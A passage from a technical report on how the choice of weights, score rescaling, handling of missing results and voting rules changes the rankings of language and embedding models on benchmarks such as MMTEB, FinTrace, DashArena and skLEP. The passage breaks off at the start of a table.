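The largest family, on surgery, also has many doubtful questions. Three medical professionals checked 49 of its scored responses, and at least one of them flagged 29 as medically incoherent. In some cases, the program had added curative surgery to the records of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignores such a change scores 0.

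Grok's lead on surgery accounts for about three quarters of its pooled lead over GPT-5. The surgery lead depends on how the models receive the records. Turk repeated 100 surgery questions but let the models look up sections of the records through a software tool. GPT-5's score rose from 0.065 to 0.235 and Grok's from 0.170 to 0.230, so Grok's advantage disappeared.

Turk's own main finding is a different reversal, between two metrics. GPT-5 ranks first and Grok last on an older metric, which measures how well the recommendations match a list agreed by expert oncologists. The rankings on the two metrics correlate at −0.49, although with only six models this could easily be chance. The pooled and equal-weight rankings correlate at +0.66. For these models, changing what the score measures affects the order more than changing the weights does.

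### Three multilingual suites with stable leaders

*MMTEB* reports dataset-level and task-level averages for 12 embedding models on three suites: a multilingual suite covering more than 250 languages, a European suite, and an Indic suite covering languages of India. In each suite, the same model ranks first under both averages. Of the 66 pairs of models, two change order between the averages in the Indic suite, and none do in the other two suites.

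One of the two Indic reversals involves GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, both built on the language model Mistral 7B. GritLM-7B leads 60.2 to 60.0 in the average over 23 datasets but trails 58.0 to 58.4 in the average over seven equally weighted tasks.

| Task | Datasets | Weight in the dataset-level average | GritLM-7B | e5-mistral-7b-instruct | GritLM-7B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 13 | 56.5% | 60.0 | 59.6 | +0.4 |
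| Bitext mining (matching sentences with their translations) | 4 | 17.4% | 58.4 | 59.1 | −0.7 |
| Retrieval | 2 | 8.7% | 79.5 | 77.3 | +2.2 |
| Semantic similarity | 1 | 4.3% | 27.2 | 23.0 | +4.2 |
| Pair classification | 1 | 4.3% | 67.8 | 73.0 | −5.2 |
| Clustering | 1 | 4.3% | 28.0 | 32.7 | −4.7 |
| Reranking | 1 | 4.3% | 84 to 85 | 84 to 85 | less than 1 |

The change comes from pair classification and clustering, which have one dataset each. GritLM-7B loses on both, which counts against it by 0.43 points in the dataset-level average and 1.41 in the task-level average. Its win on semantic similarity, another task with a single dataset, also counts for more, but it offsets less than half of that loss. The 13 classification datasets, where GritLM-7B is slightly ahead, make up more than half of the dataset-level average but a seventh of the task-level average.

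These two models are sixth and seventh in the dataset-level average. The other reversal is between tenth and eleventh, where all-mpnet-base leads all-MiniLM-L12 by 0.5 points at dataset level and trails by 0.6 at task level. Both were trained mainly for English and do badly throughout the suite. Single datasets matter here too, since all-mpnet-base is 2.4 points behind on pair classification and about 5 behind on reranking.

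The Indic leader, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, benefits from the same effect. Its lead over the runner-up grows from 3.8 points at dataset level to 6.5 at task level, almost entirely because of the one clustering dataset, where it leads by 26 points. A single dataset can therefore make a leader look much more dominant without changing any ranks.

The leader comes closest to changing in the European suite, where GritLM-7B leads multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 0.8 points in the dataset-level average and 0.4 in the task-level average. In the multilingual suite, multilingual-e5-large-instruct leads GritLM-7B by 2.3 points at dataset level and 2.0 at task level. It is ahead on six of the eight tasks, while GritLM-7B is ahead by 1.2 points on each of the other two, retrieval and reranking. If the other six tasks shared the remaining weight equally, GritLM-7B would come first only if retrieval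 and reranking together made up more than 72% of the score. Someone building a search engine might want to weight those two tasks that heavily, but both standard averages give them far less weight.

The leader therefore changes with the choice of languages but not with the choice between these two averages. *MMTEB* attributes the change mainly to training. Mistral 7B learned mostly from English text, whereas the model underlying multilingual-e5-large-instruct learned from 100 languages. The leader of the multilingual and Indic suites is also much smaller, with 560 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with GritLM-7B's 7 billion.

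The choice of datasets within one language can also matter more than the choice of average. *MMTEB* replaced the older English suite of 56 datasets with a smaller one that leaves out some datasets often used in training. Rankings on the old and new suites correlate at 0.90. By comparison, the dataset-level and task-level rankings correlate at about 0.99 in the Indic suite and exactly 1 in the other two.

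Switching averages can still reorder models whose scores are close. In the multilingual suite, it changes the gap between neighbouring models by up to 0.7 points. A change that large could erase a lead of 0.2 points but not one of 2.3, and a change of about that size erased EmbeddingGemma 2's narrow lead over its predecessor.

### MTEB under 15 ranking schemes

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tried a wider range of choices on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard, using results as of December 26, 2025. They ranked openly available models separately for each of nine tasks in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish, excluding models trained on a task's datasets. They paired five ways of combining dataset scores with three ways of weighting the datasets, giving 15 schemes. The five ways include a weighted mean and a method that measures how close a model comes to the best score on every dataset.

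One of the three weightings counts every dataset equally. Another gives more weight to datasets whose removal would change the models' overall results more. The third favours datasets where the models' scores vary widely and disagree with the scores on other datasets. All three apply to datasets within a task, so the study doesn't test the choice between dataset-level and task-level averages.

The researchers also varied the datasets. They grouped datasets whose scores across models had a correlation above 0.9, then picked one at random from each group and repeated the draw three times. This limits the influence of near-duplicates. French clustering, for example, has four datasets, three of them in one group. Those three have 75% of the weight in a plain mean, but the one drawn from them has 50%. The two best models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, stayed near the top in either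 case, while multilingual-e5-large had a low and unstable rank.

In some tasks, the same model ranks first under every scheme. Qwen3-Embedding-8B comes first for classification under all 15 schemes in English, French, German and Spanish. In French retrieval, jina-embeddings-v3 is always first and bilingual-embedding-large always second. Lower-ranked models usually change rank more between schemes.

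The study names bge-m3 as the most robust model for bitext mining in all five languages, with stable ranks across schemes and datasets. But according to its detailed results, the model's rank varies substantially between schemes in German and Spanish, and in French no single model combines consistently high ranks with low sensitivity to both the scheme and the datasets.

Other stable results come from settings where little could change. German, Hindi and Spanish each have only one clustering dataset, so every averaging scheme produces the same order. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 798 of the leaderboard's 1,037 languages that have only one dataset in total.

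Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also compared their rankings with the leaderboard's. The correlations are lowest in English, at 0.45 to 0.72 for clustering and 0.50 to 0.60 for retrieval, while in French and German most are above 0.8. The ranking scheme can't be the only cause of these differences. English multilabel classification, where a text can have several labels at once, has only one dataset, so all 15 schemes produce the same ranking. That ranking still has a correlation of only 0.57 with the leaderboard's, so the two must differ in the scores they use or the way the researchers matched them.

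The comparison across tasks is more relevant to the choice between averages. The most consistent models reach the top ten in six or seven of the nine tasks but take first place in only about two. Different models lead different tasks, so some sets of task weights could change the overall leader. The study does not calculate an overall score with equal task weights, so it doesn't show whether equal weights would change the leader.

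### Dashboards and financial tools

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) ranked seven frontier models on building interactive dashboards, which are web pages with linked charts for exploring data. Dashboards made by people were an eighth entrant. A judge model compared the entrants two at a time on 120 assignments, and a statistical model turned its 3,325 preferences into one score per entrant. GPT-5.5 came first, followed by the human dashboards and then GLM-5.2, but the uncertainty ranges of GPT-5.5 and the human dashboards overlap.

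The benchmark's assignments span 14 topics. When the researchers gave the topics equal weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose uncertainty ranges overlap, swapped places. The other 27 pairs of models kept their order. When the researchers left out one topic at a time, at most two pairs changed order, and no model moved by more than two places.

Two of the paper's other checks are weaker evidence of stability. The order stayed the same when every assignment had equal weight, but the assignments already had almost equal weight because 99% of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of the eight entrants on each of 120 assignments) were usable. Random samples of 100 assignments also produced the same top three every time, but each sample contained five sixths of the full set. With 25 assignments, the average agreement with the full ranking fell to a Kendall's tau of 0.81, which means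 that almost three of the 28 pairs were in the opposite order.

Changing the judge had a slightly larger effect than changing the topic weights. When Wang and Deng repeated a sample of the comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in place of their own judge model, two of the 28 pairs changed order.

*FinTrace* also has a stable ranking, but its robustness checks vary the weights of metrics, not of kinds of work. As the previous section described, giving its two groups of metrics equal weight swaps only the eighth and ninth of 13 models. Using the median of the nine metrics instead of the mean makes the same swap. Leaving out one metric at a time gives nine more rankings. Five match the original, and each of the other four has one of the 78 pairs of models in a different order. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stay in the top three throughout.

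Opus 4.6's lead is secure because of its scores on the individual metrics. It beats Sonnet 4.6 on eight of the nine and ties on the ninth, so no set of positive weights can put Sonnet ahead. GPT-5.4 beats Opus on two metrics, the judge's rating of whether the final answer is factually correct and a measure of how few steps the model takes. Together, these two have 22% of the weight in the published score. If the weight were split equally within each group of metrics, the two would need about 59% for GPT-5.4 to take first place.

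Qwen-3.5-9B, the model in last place, would rank ahead of Opus only if efficiency and avoiding repeated tool calls made up about 93% of the total weight. It has perfect scores on both metrics, largely because it makes so few useful calls.

Changing the judge affects *FinTrace*'s order more than most of these changes in weights. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 rises from third to second and Sonnet drops to third. Two models lower down also swap places, and Opus stays first.

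*FinTrace* publishes scores for eight categories of financial work. Opus's scores range from 0.62 on questions that need several steps of reasoning to 0.87 on currencies and alternative assets. The top three models have fairly even scores across the categories, while weaker models vary more. This suggests that changing the category weights would affect the middle of the table more than the top, but the paper does not recalculate the ranking with different weights.

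### Benchmarks disagree more than averages do

Two averages of the same results usually agree far more closely than two separate benchmarks. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compares the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks is 0.52. Without ties, this means two benchmarks rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. In *MMTEB*'s three suites, the dataset-level and task-level averages rank 1% of pairs in opposite orders.

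The averages agree so well because they use the same data. A model that does unusually well on one dataset gets some credit for it under both averages, though the amount differs. Two benchmarks with no questions in common don't share data in this way, but disagreements between them still make it possible for the averages to rank models in different orders.

Disagreement between benchmarks can be greater still when they test very different work. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tests models in conversations in the official languages of the European Union. It compares its order of five models with their order on four other leaderboards and benchmarks:

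| Ranking | What it measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | People's votes between two responses | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.40 | 3 of 10 |
| HLE | Expert questions in many subjects | 0.20 | 4 of 10 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

With only five models, one reversed pair changes tau by 0.2, so these figures cannot support a general estimate. They do show how much the ranking could depend on the weights if someone averaged such different benchmarks.

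The top of a ranking tends to be more stable than the middle when the tests change, too. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranks 29 models on tests originally written in a language and on substitutes for those tests. In one comparison, the strongest models kept their relative order, while middle and lower-ranked models often swapped places. The paper attributes this to the top models being strong enough to outweigh the noise in the tests.

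Some disagreement between benchmarks may reflect how much models have practiced each task instead of their ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work in which model rankings varied substantially across related tasks but became more alike when researchers trained every model on material for a benchmark before testing it. The paper reports a similar result without separate training data. Adapting each model to the test during testing makes the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent.

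This matters for averages because a model that has seen many problems in the GSM8K style will have a larger lead there than on other mathematics datasets, so its overall rank will depend on how much weight GSM8K gets. If all models had the same practice, the gaps between them should vary less from one dataset to another, and the choice of average should matter less. Neither study tests that last step directly.

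### What separates suites that reverse from suites that do not

The table compares the share of the total weight that each change moves with the number of pairs of models that swap places.

| Suite | Change of weights | Weight moved | Pairs that swap | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turk's clinical questions | From equal questions to equal families | 33% | 3 of 15 | Changes, by 0.002 |
| *MMTEB*, multilingual | From equal datasets to equal tasks | 24% | 0 of 66 | Same |
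| *MMTEB*, European | From equal datasets to equal tasks | 30% | 0 of 66 | Same |
| *MMTEB*, Indic | From equal datasets to equal tasks | 45% | 2 of 66 | Same |
| *DashArena* | From the published weights to equal topics | Not published | 1 of 28 | Same |
| *FinTrace* | From equal metrics to equal groups of metrics | 17% | 1 of 78 | Same |

A large shift in weight does not always change the leader. More weight shifts in the Indic suite than in the clinical benchmark, but the Indic suite's leader gains from the shift. In *Dual Exam*'s agent track, weighting the four domains equally shifts at least 23% of the total weight, and the leader stays first.

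Whether the leader changes depends mostly on whether it has a serious weakness in tasks that gain weight. Grok 4.20 is first in the clinical benchmark's two largest families and last in one of the smallest, and GPT-5 is strongest where Grok is weakest. Claude Opus 4.6 has no comparable weakness in *FinTrace* relative to the models close behind it. A maintainer can look for this pattern by comparing the leader with each close rival on every task, starting with the tasks that have the fewest questions or datasets.

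Both reversals in the Indic suite depend on tasks with only one small dataset. When the clinical benchmark's families are weighted equally, five questions on cancer stage count as much as 306 on surgery. Those five questions did not separate Grok from GPT-5, but removing them moves Claude Opus 4.7 above GPT-5.4 mini lower in the equal-weight ranking.

Models also swap more easily when their scores are close, which helps explain why most swaps happen in the middle of a table. In *MMTEB*'s Indic suite, the leader is 3.8 points ahead at dataset level, while the two pairs that swap are 0.2 and 0.5 points apart. The two models that swap in *DashArena* are also close together. If the top models on a leaderboard were this close, the leader could change just as easily.

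These cases all compare a few plausible weightings. *BenchScope* weighted six benchmarks at random, and the leader changed far more often, in 38% of trials, because random draws can put most of the weight on one or two benchmarks. A model that leads under two standard averages may therefore still rank below another model for a user whose work is concentrated on a few tasks.

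## Do score scales and missing results change the order?

Score scales and missing results can both change the order because they change how much each dataset counts. Rescaling a dataset's scores widens or narrows the gaps between models on that dataset. A missing result removes a dataset from one model's average but not from the other models' averages.

### Equal weights are not equal influence

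Even in a dataset-level average, a dataset on which models' scores differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they are close. *skLEP* (Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on nine Slovak datasets, and 12 of the models have results on all nine. Those 12 score between 96.5 and 98.2 on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), and between 56.8 and 74.3 on textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each dataset counts for a ninth of the overall score, so the gap between the best and worst model changes the overall score by 1.9 points on entailment and only 0.2 on tagging.

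Indices outside AI have the same problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) examined five of them, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a component's stated importance often differs greatly from its actual effect. This happens partly because components have unequal spread and partly because they are correlated, and components that rise and fall together reinforce each other. Because of these correlations, often no choice of weights could have given the components the importance their developers stated. Giving every dataset the same spread is therefore not enough to give each the same influence.

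The distortion is worst when datasets use different units. A tutorial for evaluma, software that combines results, has a toy example with three models (*Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*). Two datasets have scores between 0 and 1. The third measures prediction error, where lower is better, and the models' errors are 12, 28 and 45. The model with the error of 45 ranks first by raw mean, but last after the errors are converted to a scale from 1 (no error) to 0 (an error of 100).

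But this kind of error has no maximum, so the limit of 100 is a choice. With a limit of 1,000, all three errors would look small, and the model with the largest error would again narrowly rank first.

### What rescaling does to the weights

Three conversions are common. For a model's score $s$ on a dataset where a perfect score is 100 and random guessing earns $c$, the correction for chance is

$$\frac{s - c}{100 - c}$$

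Min-max rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores that any model in the table achieved on the dataset:

$$\frac{s - \min}{\max - \min}$$

A z-score uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the models' scores on the dataset:

$$\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each formula subtracts one number from the score and divides by another. The subtraction cancels out when we compare two models, so only the division affects their order. If $w_d$ is the weight of dataset $d$, $g_d$ the gap between the two models on it, and $r_d$ the number the formula divides by, the overall gap is

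$$\sum_d \frac{w_d}{r_d}\, g_d$$

Rescaling is therefore another way of choosing weights, unless the formula also cuts off extreme values, as a chance correction does when it raises every score below chance to zero.

| Method | What it divides by | Can another model's arrival change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for chance | Perfect score minus chance | No |
| Fixed references | Upper reference minus lower reference | Only if the maintainer updates the references |
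| Min-max | Highest score minus lowest | Yes, if the new model is the best or worst on a dataset |
| Z-score | Standard deviation of the scores | Yes, almost always |

Suppose model A scores 85 and model B scores 77 on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25. On an open-ended test, where guessing would score 0, A scores 40 and B scores 49.

| Model | Four-option test | After correction | Open-ended test | Raw mean | Corrected mean |
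|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80.0 | 40 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| B | 77 | 69.3 | 49 | 63.0 | 59.2 |

B leads in the raw mean, but A leads after the correction for guessing, which stretches A's 8-point advantage on the four-option test to 10.7 points. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 85, and the correction brings that back to about 80. This works only if the model guesses at random among all four options. If it can rule out two of them, it guesses right half the time, and its corrected score is still too high.

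With min-max rescaling, the order of A and B can depend on a third model that is worse than both. If model C scores 25 on the four-option test and 30 on the open-ended one, the ranges are 60 and 19 points, and B beats A by 0.93 to 0.76. If C instead scores 65 and 0, the ranges are 20 and 49, and A beats B by 0.91 to 0.80. Z-scores give the same reversal. Without C, A and B would tie under both methods, because each would be the best on one test and the worst on the other.

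*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data science agents on prediction competitions, uses min-max rescaling, giving the best model in each competition a 1 and the worst a 0. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses z-scores, rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and notes that scores may shift as models and benchmarks are added. A 10-point gap on that scale is always one standard deviation, which can be a large difference in ability on one task and a trivial one on another. If all the models are nearly equal on a dataset, both methods magnify differences that may be noise.

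Fixed references keep a model's score from depending on which other models are in the table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rescaled each evaluation between a lower and an upper reference score, but it raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared. Its overall scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same references.

### Relative error reduction

de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2023), in *DUMB*, a Dutch benchmark, proposed measuring how much of a baseline model's error another model removes. If $b$ is the baseline's score, the relative error reduction is

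$$\frac{s - b}{100 - b}$$

An improvement from 80 to 85 removes 5 of the 20 missing points, or 25% of the error. The formula is the correction for chance, with a real model instead of random guessing as the baseline. De Vries and colleagues kept the baseline fixed so that later studies could refer to it even when testing different models.

skLEP adopted the measure with SlovakBERT, a Slovak language model, as its baseline. SlovakBERT scores 98.0 on tagging and 74.4 on question answering. One more point would remove 51% of its error on tagging but only 4% on question answering. For someone who has to correct a model's mistakes by hand, halving the number of mistakes matters more than a small reduction in a large number, so a point near the ceiling may deserve more weight.

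The resulting weights are very uneven, though. Tagging and sentiment analysis, where SlovakBERT scores 97.6, together have 22% of the weight in the plain mean, but 69% after dividing by the baseline's error. If some of the remaining "errors" on such datasets are mistakes in the answer key, the measure magnifies those too.

In skLEP, for example, XLM-R Large beats SlovakBERT on six of the nine datasets, but its average error reduction is −11.9%. The average is negative because of sentiment analysis, where XLM-R Large scores 3 points lower. That is about 31 of 1,042 reviews, but it counts as a 125% increase in error. Without that dataset, the average would be +2.3%.

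mDeBERTaV3-Base, a multilingual model, ranks first by both the plain mean and error reduction. Among the 12 models with complete results, 4 of the 66 pairs change order. In all four, XLM-R Large or DeBERTaV3-Large falls behind a smaller model with a lower plain mean.

The choice of baseline also matters. HPLT BERT, one of those smaller models, leads XLM-R Large by 10.6 percentage points of error reduction when SlovakBERT is the baseline. If XLM-R Large were the baseline, the lead would be only 0.4 points, mainly because XLM-R Large's larger error on sentiment analysis would reduce that dataset's weight.

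### Two evaluation setups with nearly opposite rankings

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied rescaling and averaging alongside six other choices. They used 80 datasets in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, and 26 models that each have 2 billion parameters and differ only in their training text. A developer might train small models like these to choose the training text for a larger one.

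In their most striking example, two setups rank six Norwegian models with a Kendall's tau of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs are in opposite orders. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 comes first under one setup and last under the other. But the setups differ in five ways:

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Correction for chance | Z-scores |
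| Average | Task-level | Dataset-level |
| Question format | The model rates each answer without seeing the others | The model sees all the answers and picks a letter |
| Adjustment for the length of an answer | None | Per character |
| Metric | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |

We therefore can't tell from the example how much of the reversal comes from the average. Qian and colleagues compare pairs of setups that differ only in that choice, but they measure signal quality, not how often models change places. They check whether scores rise steadily during training, whether the best model scores clearly above random guessing, and whether the ranking stays the same from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) to the next. The dataset-level average does better in 56% of these comparisons and the task-level average in 44%. The paper classes the choice as low-impact.

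The overall difference is small, but some individual differences are larger. All three of the paper's selection methods favour the task-level average for the 2-billion-parameter models in French. On Norwegian tasks where models write text, the task-level average wins 98% of comparisons on distance from random guessing but only 29% on steady improvement.

The metric affects signal quality much more. For these small models, the probability of the correct answer gives the better signal in 93% of its comparisons, and accuracy does in 6%. Rating answers separately gives the better signal in 76%, compared with 20% for picking a letter. The metric and the question format are therefore more likely causes of the reversal than the choice of average, though the study doesn't test that directly.

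When the metric is accuracy, correcting for chance or leaving scores alone gives a clearly better signal than min-max rescaling or z-scores. When the metric is the probability of the correct answer, all four options do about equally well.

### Why results go missing

Large tables of model scores are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the table. Results for popular models on popular benchmarks are overrepresented.

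How best to handle missing results depends on why they are missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates the three standard cases from statistics. Results are "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to the scores, as when a server fails. They are "missing at random" if known facts, such as a model's release date, account for any connection between the gaps and the scores. They are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the unseen scores themselves, as when a developer withholds a bad result. In this last case, mirt, a common program for estimating ability, consistently failed to produce an estimate.

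Different remedies can put different models first. Suppose model A has no result on the last of four datasets:

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean of available scores | Mean of shared datasets | Mean with estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 72 | 62 | missing | 72.0 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 65 | 45 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
| C | 76 | 70 | 61 | 70 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 69.3 |

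Model A has no score on dataset 4. A ranks first if each model's average uses whatever scores it has, B ranks first if the average uses only the three datasets all the models share, and C ranks first if A's missing score is replaced with an estimate. That estimate is 58.5, which is the other models' mean of 57.5 on dataset 4 plus 1 point, because A is 1 point above their average on the other three datasets.

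### Skipping gaps or dropping datasets

Leaving a missing dataset out of a model's average assumes that the dataset is about as hard for the model as the ones it has results for. If it isn't, the comparison is open to Simpson's paradox. Filling the gap with the model's own mean doesn't help, since it leaves a plain average unchanged. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) fills gaps with the model's own mean for some models in a table of about 1.1 million question-level results, 4.3% of which are missing. For the other models, it trains a neural network to predict the missing results.

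The same problem can occur within a dataset. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flags scores that count only the questions whose answers the marking software could read, sometimes a small fraction of those attempted. If a model attempts 100 questions and the software can read 20 of the answers, 18 of them correct, the model scores 90%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower the score to 18%.

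Comparing models only on shared datasets removes this unfairness but can discard most of the evidence. Among the complete tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed, one has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Dropping datasets also changes what the average measures. If a task's only dataset is dropped, the task no longer counts toward the score.

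A maintainer could keep more data by comparing each pair of models on the datasets where both have results. But these comparisons may not form a ranking, because model A could beat B on one dataset, B could beat C on another, and C could beat A on a third.

Dropping models with missing results, instead of dropping datasets, preserves the mix of tasks but may exclude the best model. The evaluma tutorial does this with 19 geospatial datasets, keeping only models that have results on all of them.

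### Estimating the missing scores

Imputation fills gaps with estimates, on the assumption that a model's known scores reveal how it would do elsewhere. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, first adjusts for each model's general strength and each benchmark's difficulty, much like the estimate for model A above. It then adds two factors that capture patterns such as a group of models doing especially well on coding. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, the estimates had a median error of 4.6 points.

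The estimates are accurate enough to separate models that are far apart. On a typical benchmark, they put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, but only 83.8% when close pairs were included. An error of 4.6 points on one of ten datasets moves the overall average by 0.46 points, enough to erase a lead as narrow as EmbeddingGemma 2's.

Imputation also tends to miss a model's isolated weakness, because the model's other scores show no sign of it. A weakness of this kind erased Grok 4.20's lead when the clinical benchmark's families had equal weight.

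*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) fills in missing ranks instead of missing scores. If two models have results on a dataset and a third does not, the third could come first, second or last. The method treats these as equally likely, so the untested model beats the better of the other two with probability 1/3 and the worse with probability 2/3. It adds up these probabilities over all datasets and ranks the models by a Borda count. This assumes that an untested model is average, which penalises a strong model with many gaps and helps a weak one.

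Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from real benchmarks and compared their ranking method with ranking by the mean of the available scores. Their method's rankings stayed closer to those from complete data. Over about 2,000 rankings with varying amounts of missing data, the two methods ranked the same model first 52% of the time on one benchmark and 10% to 20% of the time on three others.

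### Ranking models from partial records

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, avoid filling gaps altogether. ONEBench pools questions from many benchmarks and ranks the models that answered each one. It then fits a Plackett-Luce model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$. If a set of models $S$ answered a question, the probability that model $i$ ranks first is

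$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j}$$

The same rule then gives the probability of second place among the remaining models, and so on. The method picks the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely. Each question's ranking includes only the models that answered it, so a hard question doesn't count against them. Each question is one voter, so larger datasets have more influence, as in a question-level average.

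The researchers compared the results with rankings by mean score on four leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards cover language models, and the other two, VHELM and LMMs-Eval, cover models that also process images.

| Leaderboard | Kendall's tau with the mean-score ranking |
|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 |
| HELM | 0.88 |
| VHELM | 0.80 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 |

These correlations changed little when the researchers removed up to 95% of the results. But the method can still disagree with the average it replaces. On LMMs-Eval, a tau of 0.64 means that the two put about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders, even before any more results are removed.

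The removals were also random, unlike the gaps in public tables. Plackett-Luce gives each model a single strength for all kinds of work. If a developer tests a coding specialist only on coding, the model will win most of its comparisons and get a high overall strength, even if it is poor at everything else. The method also can't place two groups of models on one scale unless a chain of comparisons links them.

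Ghosh and colleagues' own results suggest that giving each model a single strength is too simple. When they ranked models on 1,000 questions about a specific concept, the average tau with the overall ranking was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for 1,000 random questions. They also note that Plackett-Luce can rank one model above another in each of two sets of questions but below it when the sets are combined, although they found this wasn't a problem in practice.

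A maintainer can sometimes settle the order without estimating a missing score, by calculating what score a model would need to overtake another. In the four-dataset example, A beats C only if A scores more than 61 on dataset 4. In skLEP, the two ModernBERT models have no result for question answering, and their published averages exclude that task. Even a perfect 100 on it would bring the better of the two to only 77.3, below the next model's 78.5, so the missing results can't affect any other model's place.

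## Do ranks, win rates or ability estimates avoid the problem?

Ranks and win rates remove differences in scale between datasets, but they don't determine how much each dataset should count. A task with ten datasets still counts ten times as much as a task with one. Ability estimates take their weights from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which depends on the questions in the suite.

### Four ways to count the votes

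Voting methods treat each dataset as a voter that ranks the models from best to worst. They use the order of the scores and ignore the size of the gaps. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on three datasets and B, C, A on two others.

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model below it on each dataset. A gets 2 points from each of the first three datasets and none from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of the first three and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points in all, so B wins.

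The mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats. Here each model has two rivals on five datasets, so its win rate is its Borda points divided by 10. B's win rate is 70%, A's is 60% and C's is 20%. Without ties, win rates and Borda points always produce the same order, because the win rate divides every model's points by the same number.

Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and favours whichever does better on more datasets. A beats B by three datasets to two and C by the same margin, so A wins. A model that beats every rival this way is called a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. Some results have no Condorcet winner. If three datasets rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

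The Kemeny consensus avoids these circles by choosing the complete ranking that conflicts least with the datasets. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs of models that each dataset puts in the opposite order and adds up the counts. In the five-dataset example, the ranking A, B, C has no conflicts with the first three datasets and two with each of the others, for a total of 4. The ranking B, A, C has 5 conflicts and B, C, A has 6. A therefore comes first under the Kemeny consensus, as it does under pairwise majority, while B comes first under the Borda count and the mean win rate.

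Ten models can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and finding the Kemeny consensus soon becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Researchers often use the Borda count as an approximation because it is quick to compute. The total conflict of a Borda ranking is at most five times that of the Kemeny consensus.

### The case against the mean

Voting avoids the problems of scale described in the previous section, because converting a dataset's scores to another scale doesn't change the order of the models on that dataset. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed ranking language systems by voting, mainly for this reason.

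On the language benchmarks GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, switching from the mean to the Borda count did not change the top system. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82. The order changed more below first place, and on XTREME the third-best system by the mean came sixth by Borda count.

Colombo and colleagues also found that voting rankings changed less when they dropped some tasks. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks. The mean put more than three quarters of pairs in the wrong order after two to five reversals, while a two-step Borda count did so only after 10 or 11. But in most settings the reversed tasks also had wider gaps between systems than the others, so the test partly measured the effect of scale.

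Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of voting rules in *VOTE'N'RANK*. The most striking changes involved the human baseline, the scores that people achieved on the same tests. On GLUE, it ranked 15th by the mean but second under plurality, which counts only first places, and under the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. On SuperGLUE, a language model led by the mean, but the human baseline came first under both of these rules and under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of systems it beats minus the number that beat it.

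Rofin and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.24 between the Borda and mean rankings on SuperGLUE, against 0.91 in the earlier study. The low figure is probably an error, because the same paper says that the two rankings of 22 systems have the same systems in their top five and bottom seven, and share six of their top seven. With those overlaps, tau would be about 0.4 even if the rankings disagreed on the order of every other pair.

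### More datasets still mean more votes

The three-model example from earlier still has a different leader under each average when the rankings on each dataset count as votes. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on the large dataset in task 1; B, C, A on the two small datasets in task 1; and C, A, B on the only dataset in task 2. The table shows each model's average Borda points when the votes have different weights.

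| Weight of each dataset's vote | Model A | Model B | Model C |
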